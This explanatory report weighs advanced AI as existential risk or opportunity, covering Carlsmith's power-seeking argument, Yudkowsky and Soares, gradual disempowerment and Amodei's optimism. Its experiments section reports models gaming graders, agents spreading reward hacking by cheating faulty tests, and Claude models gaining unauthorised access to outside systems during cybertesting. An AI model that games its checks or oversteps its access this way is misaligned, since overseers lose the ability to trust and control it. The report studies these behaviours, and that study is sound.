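# Advanced AI as existential risk or opportunity, and religious and economic opposition to it

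## What the disagreement is about

In the current debate, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from writing and programming to making images and operating a computer. Several companies are trying to build AI that matches or outdoes people at nearly all mental work. Some who expect them to succeed think the result could end the human species. Others expect it to cure diseases and make the world rich, and quite a few people think either could happen. Much of the public objects to AI for reasons that have little to do with these forecasts, such as religious faith, jobs, electricity bills, and who will own the proceeds.

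Most of the evidence on that opposition is American and is hard to apply to other countries. In *VET* (2026), the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris, who studies how people talk about AI, warns that attitudes vary a great deal between countries. Morris contrasts the American backlash against data centers with Europe's wish for its own models and data centers, and says attitudes in China and parts of the Global South differ again.

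### The terms

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and treats probability separately. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss. Genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

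In this report, "existential risk" means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A world war fought with conventional weapons does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom calls such catastrophes "endurable", but adds that this does not mean acceptable. The term also covers some outcomes in which nobody dies, such as a future where human life continues but its prospects are lost for good. Morris uses the term more narrowly, for literal extinction, so two people who quote a figure for "existential risk" may not be estimating the same thing.

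The wider sense of "existential risk" is more open to dispute than the sense limited to extinction, because it depends on a view of what humanity's prospects are. One of Bostrom's categories is a future in which humankind never develops into "posthumanity", and a reader who doesn't want that development is unlikely to consider its absence a disaster.

Bostrom also held that a risk can be real for the people making a decision even if the harm later proves to have been impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk given what people knew at the time. Probabilities of this kind are degrees of belief, including the percentages experts give for human extinction.

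"Advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including systems that nobody has built yet. Companies often call roughly the same thing "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chess programs have long beaten every human player, but they don't count as superintelligent because they excel at only one task. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now.

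Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem in 1960, warning that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a common definition covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behavior, but scientists still cannot tell what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier systems have. Most alignment research therefore concerns only behavior. But a system that behaves well in tests may not do so in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that it had become more common for models to tell test settings from real ones.

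People also disagree about whose aims count. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) discusses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of what an AI might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. These can conflict. A system that follows a user's instructions to the letter may damage the user's interests. A system can also be aligned with a criminal, if it serves the criminal faithfully. The paper argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended use, though it does not claim that every alignment problem is unsolvable. It also argues that successful alignment would not make society safe, because systems that are harmless individually can weaken institutions when millions of people use them.

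Development and deployment also need separating. Development is building and training a model, and deployment is putting it to use. Bengio and colleagues describe the sequence:

- Developers collect and clean data.
- They pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.
- They refine it with further examples and feedback.
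- They combine it with other software into a product.
- They release the product, then monitor and update it.

A company can also deploy a model to its own staff while outsiders know little about it. A patient who refuses an AI diagnosis, or a union that keeps AI out of a workplace, limits deployment but doesn't directly stop a company from training its next model. A data center moratorium (a temporary ban on approving new data centers, usually by a local or state government) can limit both training and deployment, because both take large amounts of computing hardware. Adoption (how many people or firms use AI, and how much) can rise while public acceptance falls.

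### What AI can do in December 2026

The best models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, pursuing a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser and a code editor. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics and found security flaws in widely used software that human experts had missed. A careful summary by Bengio and colleagues, based on evidence published before December 2025, soon went out of date. They wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, and listed multi-day projects and mathematics that needs novel insight among the things AI could not do. More than a billion people use AI, though many of them see little of these newer abilities. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column described a public that finds AI modestly useful,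 as a cleverer kind of search, while many of the people who build it fear that it could destroy humanity.

### Two disputes

People arguing about AI tend to mix two disputes. One is about the stakes, meaning how large and how likely the dangers and benefits of advanced AI are. The other is about legitimacy, meaning whether it is right to build and use AI at all, and who gains and who loses from it.

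Settling whether AI is an existential risk or an opportunity would not settle the religious and economic objections to it, or vice versa. Even if everyone agreed that AI was perfectly safe and would double the world's income, people could still disagree about whether the owners of the data centers should keep the money, whether people living nearby should pay more for electricity, and whether machines should comfort the bereaved. And a misaligned superintelligence would be no less dangerous if the public owned every AI company in equal shares.

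Experts' disagreement about existential risk from AI seems to rest more on causal beliefs and forecasts than on values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. It sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and value judgments, paired optimists with pessimists, and identified the premises at the root of each disagreement. On existential risk, causal beliefs made up 40.1% of these root premises and forecasts 25.7%. Value judgments made up 11.1%, less than their share of all the premises. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether a catastrophic failure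 would leave a second chance.

The dispute over legitimacy is about forecasts as well as values. On jobs, Koçak and colleagues traced 47.8% of the roots of disagreement to forecasts and only 6.7% to value judgments. Some pairs of speakers do disagree over values, however. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread without deliberate policy, which evidence could in principle settle. They also disagree about what is owed to people harmed by a change that is good on average, which is not a question evidence could settle. On AI companions, value judgments and definitions seemed to matter more, because the speakers disagreed about whether a bond with a machine counts as a human good, but the sample was too small to be sure.

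These results describe guests on one podcast, not the public. The speakers also left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated, so the method could miss conflicts of value. Koçak and colleagues tried to reconstruct the unstated premises. They also point out that an earlier project, in which opposing experts argued for months, similarly traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs.

The disputes are separate, so a person can combine answers to them in any way. The table shows only the danger, not the other stakes, and its placements are rough.

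| | Accepts the building and selling of AI | Objects to what AI does to society, or to who gains and who pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks the danger from advanced AI is grave** | Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction and sells frontier models | Bernie Sanders, US senator, who has proposed both a ban on superintelligence and a national data center moratorium |
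| **Thinks it slight or remote** | Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist, author of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, authors of *The AI Con*, who hold that AI has no real understanding and that adopting it spreads racial bias |

Morris sorts public talk about AI by how good or bad the speaker thinks it is and by how powerful and fast-moving the speaker thinks it is. Amodei appears both among the enthusiasts, for *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on AI's benefits, and among those who warn of extinction. He is hard to place on a single scale from favorable to hostile because he fears the technology and still builds it.

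The two disputes also affect each other. Some critics say that talk of extinction diverts attention from job losses and misinformation, although Morris cites research by Hoes and Gilardi (2025) in which such talk raised people's fear of extinction without lowering their concern about other harms. Axios observed that critics see hypocrisy or marketing when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development.

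### From Good to the extinction statement

The dispute over stakes dates to about 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes this condition in full.

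Both camps can claim Good as a predecessor. The passages in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* omit his condition about control but include his opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. They also include his forecast that one would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Sceptics have reason to cite that forecast because it was wrong.

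Bostrom's 2002 paper listed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the possible causes of sudden extinction, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which we might be living. Its example was a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculator to do it, killing the person who asked. In *Superintelligence*, a short 2009 essay that shares its title with a later book, Bostrom called human brain power arguably the chief limit on how fast civilization develops, a premise from which optimists about AI also start.

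Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership. Bostrom left open whether human-level AI would take years or centuries, but argued that superintelligence would follow surprisingly quickly once it came and would be hard to control. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many leading researchers thought the idea implausible, or a distraction from AI's nearer benefits and moral problems. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". At the time, AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. Progress since then has weakened the objection that AI is too feeble to worry about. People still call the idea a distraction, an objection that does not depend on how capable AI is.

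By 2023 some of the field's most eminent scientists had taken up the warning. On May 30 of that year the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, announced the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, signed it. So did the heads of the companies building the most powerful systems: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and professors at Chinese universities. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

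The signatures show that worry about extinction had become respectable among experts. They show much less about how likely those experts thought extinction was, because the sentence they signed contains no probability or date. Morris reports that some signatories may only have wanted to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time, while headlines suggested that extinction might be near. The sentence also contains no remedy, unlike other appeals such as a 2025 statement on superintelligence and the 2026 calls for a slowdown.

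### When legitimacy became a mass concern

Scholars were questioning AI's legitimacy well before most people had used it. In 2021, Bender and three co-authors attacked large language models as "stochastic parrots", machines that produce fluent text without understanding. OpenAI launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022, and it gained a hundred million users within two months. Ordinary people began to encounter AI at work, in school and on their screens, and could find themselves living next to the data centers that run it.

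The dispute over legitimacy had become a mass concern in the United States by early 2026, though no single date marks the change. By then Morris could treat the backlash against data centers as an established fact. Axios wrote in September 2026 that much of the hostility had until then centered on lost jobs, deepfakes (fabricated images and recordings of real people), power bills and data centers. A poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023 had already found most Americans saying that AI threatens humanity's future, but that fear had not driven politics the way these other concerns did.

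That changed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, members of Congress from both parties called for new rules. They included Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in AI, who called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Sanders, who had already proposed the data center moratorium and the ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators the following week.

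## The case that advanced AI is an existential risk

Most people who fear extinction from AI expect companies to build systems that are very good at reaching goals, get the goals somewhat wrong, and then find that nobody can stop the systems. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) split this worry into six premises and gave each one a probability, so that readers could say where they disagreed. Although he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for research on such risks, he put the overall probability at only about 5%. Others who make the argument think catastrophe is almost certain.

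### Six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls "APS" systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain from having power over people. All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

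| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
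| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first two premises look stronger than they did in 2021. Companies now sell AI agents and compete to make them more capable. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would roughly double the total, to about 10%. But the other probabilities might change too. Carlsmith kept the third premise at 40% partly because fifty years is a long time for researchers to make progress, and they will have much less time if APS systems arrive soon.

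Carlsmith found the third premise the hardest to judge. He thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, but a product only has to behave well in the conditions it encounters. Developers can restrict those conditions and train against any power-seeking they see, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many faults before release. However, a system might do well in tests by pretending to be safer than it is, or a company in a hurry might release a system it knew was unreliable.

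The damage in the fourth premise is about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, but still far short of the end of human power. Carlsmith thought that accidents on this scale would provoke recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, much as accidents held back nuclear power in countries like the United States. But he thought this correction could fail if AI improved too fast for anyone to learn from the early accidents, particularly if AI was doing the research. It could also fail if safer methods cost more, so that careful companies fell behind reckless ones. And a misaligned system might behave well for years because an open bid for power was not yet worth the risk, while gaining power by peaceful means, such as selling people things they want.

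Carlsmith argues that an AI system could seek power without a human-like drive for it, because power helps with almost any goal. This is a reply to the common objection that the case for existential risk treats machines as if they were people. According to that objection, humans compete for power because evolution made them that way, and nobody has to build the same drive into software. Carlsmith replies that a system whose goal was to cure a disease or make money for its owner would do better with more computers, more funds and no interruptions, whatever it felt. It could harm people without hating them, if they were in its way or were using something it could use. Carlsmith contrasts this with the dangers of other technologies, such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

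That seems a good answer about emotions, but it still assumes that the system has fairly stable goals and pursues them over long periods. The Singapore Consensus leaves open whether today's frontier systems do.

Writers on AI risk often point to chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on humans, a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people have a good deal of control over how they build AI.

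One objection to the sixth premise is that losing power to very intelligent systems might not be so bad if they worked out what was right and then did it. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence leads to good aims. A program built to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it gets cleverer. He doesn't insist that humans keep power forever, and thinks that sharing it with AI might turn out to be right, but he worries that people will lose it by accident, before they have understood the choice.

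### How far to trust the 5%

Carlsmith was unsure of his estimate. His low and high guesses for the six premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He admitted that he discussed the subject mainly with people who already worried about it, and that detailed predictions like his tend to be wrong.

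Critics say that a chain of premises can yield any number, and they are largely right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, calls one form of the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so every added step lowers the answer. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. People also find it hard to imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true, and they keep judging each new step by present standards. A catastrophe could also happen without some of the premises, which is why Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound.

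As a check, he rewrote the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, since he was used to thinking in terms of the first version and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. In reply to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he pointed out that leaving a claim undivided can also mislead, because it can hide how many separate things would have to be true.

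*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a more basic objection, about how Carlsmith frames the question. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for catastrophe to come about. The reviewer would rather ask what would have to happen for the world to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and suspects that Carlsmith's framing biases everyone toward low estimates. The reviewer's question can lead to a much higher estimate. Suppose that safety required three successes, such as a technical solution, its use by every leading company and a treaty, and that each had an 80% chance given the ones before. The chance of achieving all three would be 51%, leaving a 49% risk.

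The total is therefore of little use on its own. The steps are more useful because they show what a sceptic has to deny. For example, someone who assigns the third premise a probability of 5% and accepts Carlsmith's other numbers gets a total of about 0.6%.

### Whether developers can choose what an AI wants

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied this danger for many years, and Nate Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue against the hope in Carlsmith's third premise. They believe losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

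The argument begins with how companies make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually find the line responsible for a fault. To make a frontier model, engineers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and they can't yet read those numbers well enough to tell what aims the model has. Mind Matters (2025), an outlet sceptical of strong claims about AI, summarizes the first steps of the argument: modern AI is "grown not crafted", and people who grow something lose control over what it becomes. Many different inner aims could lead a model to give equally good answers during training, so the developers get one of these aims without having chosen it.

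Soares explained the next step on the podcast Clearer Thinking with an example from human evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat healthily, given the food available. After people invented fast food and Oreos, the same taste led people to eat unhealthily. Soares expects something similar of AI that is helpful today: "You don't get what you train for." A small gap between what a system pursues and what its makers wanted may not matter while the system is weak, but it may matter enormously once the system can remake its surroundings.

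Yudkowsky and Soares think such a system would kill everyone, because few of the goals it might end up with would require people to survive. They also think humanity would get only one attempt. Roman Yampolskiy, the pessimist of the two podcast guests described earlier, holds a similar view. In the argument Koçak and colleagues extracted from his interview, guaranteeing permanent safety is like building a perpetual motion machine, because it would require writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Yann LeCun, the optimist, expects defenses to improve along with attacks. He imagines each person having an AI assistant that works like a spam filter and is at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them.

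One weakness in the comparison with evolution is that developers can test a model, look inside it to some extent and train it again, while evolution could not go back and adjust human tastes after they led people to fast food. Testing and retraining won't be enough if the system shows its real aims only once it is too strong to correct, but they give developers many chances to fix problems before then. The slogan about not getting what you train for is also too broad, because it covers both a slightly pushy assistant and a machine that kills everyone. The book's near-certainty depends on the error being large, lasting and fatal.

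In an essay that a forum reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the AI company Mechanize objects that nothing could prove Yudkowsky and Soares's theory wrong. The objection has some merit, since they can count an AI's bad behavior as support and answer that good behavior now tells us little about later behavior. But researchers can already test one part of the theory, namely whether training gives a model the aim its developers intended or merely one that earns the same score.

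### Misaligned behavior in experiments

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A model trained this way might try to do what its developers want, or it might try to get a high score from the grader. The two kinds of model act the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

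To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They used documents instead of stating what the grader rewards in the instructions, because a capable model might have recognized a test and acted accordingly.

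They ran this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

To check whether later versions were just more responsive to anything they had read, Højmark and colleagues used trivial choices of coding style, such as the type of quotation mark, across 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some sets than in others. When the documents set users against developers and left the grader out, behavior changed comparatively little. In a separate test, they examined an open model that had been trained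 to cheat on its tasks. The grader's supposed wishes shifted its behavior by 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results support the narrow claim that training can produce a model with an aim its makers did not choose. They also make safety tests less reassuring, because a model that seeks graders' approval will score well on those too. However, the o3 versions had not been through safety training, so they were not the product that OpenAI sold. Seeking good marks is also different from seeking power. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in the extreme such a model might try to seize control of the grading, but they did not observe that in this experiment. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, and the second would be much more worrying.

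Most tests of this kind involve one AI at a time, while companies increasingly run agents in teams. Vaid (2026) reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents, from six frontier models, got programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit an honest solution anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by using a trick to pass the faulty test.

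Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, each agent could open a file showing teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer read the code, it rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file went on to cheat.

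Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheat in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%.

Some of Vaid's results are more reassuring. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. Warnings from honest agents worked well in some settings. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but one warning cut that to 12 and a second cut it to 2. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for agents that had started with an empty file). This carried over less when a fresh agent took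 over from written notes, with the figure falling to 39%. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

The experiments show that a model can pass a test alone and still behave badly among other agents, so testing models one by one can miss bad behavior. They don't show agents trying to gain power or escape human control. The agents seem to have treated acceptance of the behavior as permission, and many gave that acceptance as their reason. This resembles a bad workplace culture more than a plot, but such a culture among machines that run a bank or a power grid could do a lot of harm.

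Sceptics call such experiments contrived, and Vaid did plant the first cheat in most of them and include a trap in every task. But in one experiment with no planted cheat, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a single sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. A real employer might well write something similar.

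Real incidents are a better answer to the charge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking that are in place for ordinary customers.

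Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them online. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Misbehavior of this sort has therefore occurred outside the laboratory, but rarely, and none of it amounted to an attempt to gain power.

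### Why reviewers judged the risk low in 2026

Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, provide the most direct assessment of the danger from existing models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. The report rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

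In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit than Anthropic did to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

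Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusion changed.

If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, they will not stay safe as they improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. The ability to do AI research matters most, because it could produce the fast improvement that Carlsmith feared and that I. J. Good predicted in the 1960s. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

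Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were getting harder to measure. One reason is that models now score so high on Anthropic's best tests of research ability that the tests can measure little of any further gains.

A more capable model would not necessarily be dangerous. Alignment and safeguards could also improve, and the reviewers' complaint was about missing evidence. But the "low" rating offers limited reassurance, because it applied to the models of July 2026 and rested largely on what they could not yet do.

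### Losing control gradually

AI could also lead to catastrophe slowly, even if no system misbehaves. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over society bit by bit, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Firms and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, firms that keep relying on people will lose ground to their rivals, and governments will have less reason to give people what they want once they no longer rely on them.

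Alignment in the usual sense would not prevent this outcome, because it could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked. The experiments with cheating agents therefore have little bearing on it. It would count as an existential catastrophe in the wider sense even if humanity survived. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which AI spreads through the economy, pushes people out of paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. No single system or event causes this. Much of the remedy would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met, which an AI company's safety team cannot do. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination and comprehensive regulation as well as more research.

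The argument assumes less about machines than Carlsmith's does, and more about politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts and identifies their shared assumption that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their power. This is a strong assumption, because people who are losing their income and standing tend to vote, strike and sue, any of which might interrupt the advance. They might also keep control without working, as pensioners do now, if they still had votes and owned a share of the machines.

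But votes and property are only worth something while courts and governments enforce them, and those institutions would depend less and less on people. No experiment can show which of these forces would be stronger. Much would probably depend on how early people acted, because workers can't stop production by striking once factories no longer employ them.

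## The case that advanced AI is mainly an opportunity

Optimists about advanced AI often agree with pessimists that machines will soon outdo people at nearly all mental work, but disagree about what follows. Optimists think a shortage of skilled thinking holds back medicine, science and economic growth, and that AI could end this shortage. A company can copy a trained model as many times as its computers allow, whereas a new biologist takes about 25 years to raise and educate. If many of the copies work on research, including research into better AI, progress speeds up.

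How much advanced AI speeds up progress depends on what else is scarce. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) analyzes this in detail using the economic concept of marginal returns. An air force that is short of planes gains little from extra pilots. Amodei likewise asks how much greater intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon.

The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory robots or human assistants. Millions of copies run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doesn't expect it to transform the world in days, because five things would hold it back:

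- The physical world has its own pace. Cells grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the behavior of governments.
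- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by using cells in a dish to learn things that now require experiments on live animals.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's main forecast is that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, about ten times the usual pace. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or changing living things. Examples include CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and mRNA vaccines. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as frequent.

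He gives several reasons. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries came much later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about the CRISPR component of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often began as cheap side interests. And many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

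Some of this evidence weakens Amodei's case. He also mentions that promising work, including the research behind mRNA vaccines, waited years because other scientists didn't support it. The idea already existed but institutions failed to back it, and they might also fail to back the ideas of a million extra geniuses. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on an economics blog, argues more generally that human failings, institutions and laws hold progress back more than Amodei allows.

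A more basic doubt, raised on the blog Noahpinion, is that becoming smarter may be like making a ball rounder, where each improvement eventually matters less than the last. This would be a less serious problem for Amodei's forecast than for one that depended on a single unimaginably brilliant machine, because millions of fast researchers could achieve a lot even if none was much cleverer than the best human.

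His list of likely results includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150. He warns that the details will almost certainly be wrong.

The cancer figure is the easiest to check. Amodei points out that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, the death rate would fall by about 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. AI would therefore have to do more than speed up the existing trend tenfold. Amodei expects it to, through drugs that catch tumors very early and treatments fitted to the genes of each cancer. The lifespan forecast is harder to justify because it depends on slowing aging. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, but mostly, as he acknowledges,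 because fewer people died young of disease.

### Clinical trials

Even a very clever AI would have to wait for tests on people. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four in the laboratory and six in trials. If AI made the laboratory work ten times as fast, the drug would still take 6.4 years. If the trials also shrank to one year, the total would fall to 1.4 years, and most of the time saved would come from the shorter trials.

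Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need a huge study to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Drugs that work very well win approval faster. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. His forecast assumes about a year per drug, with a great many drugs in trials at once.

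Testing a vaccine within a year is plausible during a pandemic, when many people are catching the disease. It is much less plausible for a drug against aging, because nobody can tell in a year whether a treatment adds decades to life. Amodei hopes that scientists will find reliable biological markers of aging to measure instead. But someone would first have to show that changing those markers lengthens life, which could also take a long time.

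### How optimists regard the danger

Some optimists think AI itself poses negligible danger, some think people can manage the danger, and some think the danger and the benefit are both enormous.

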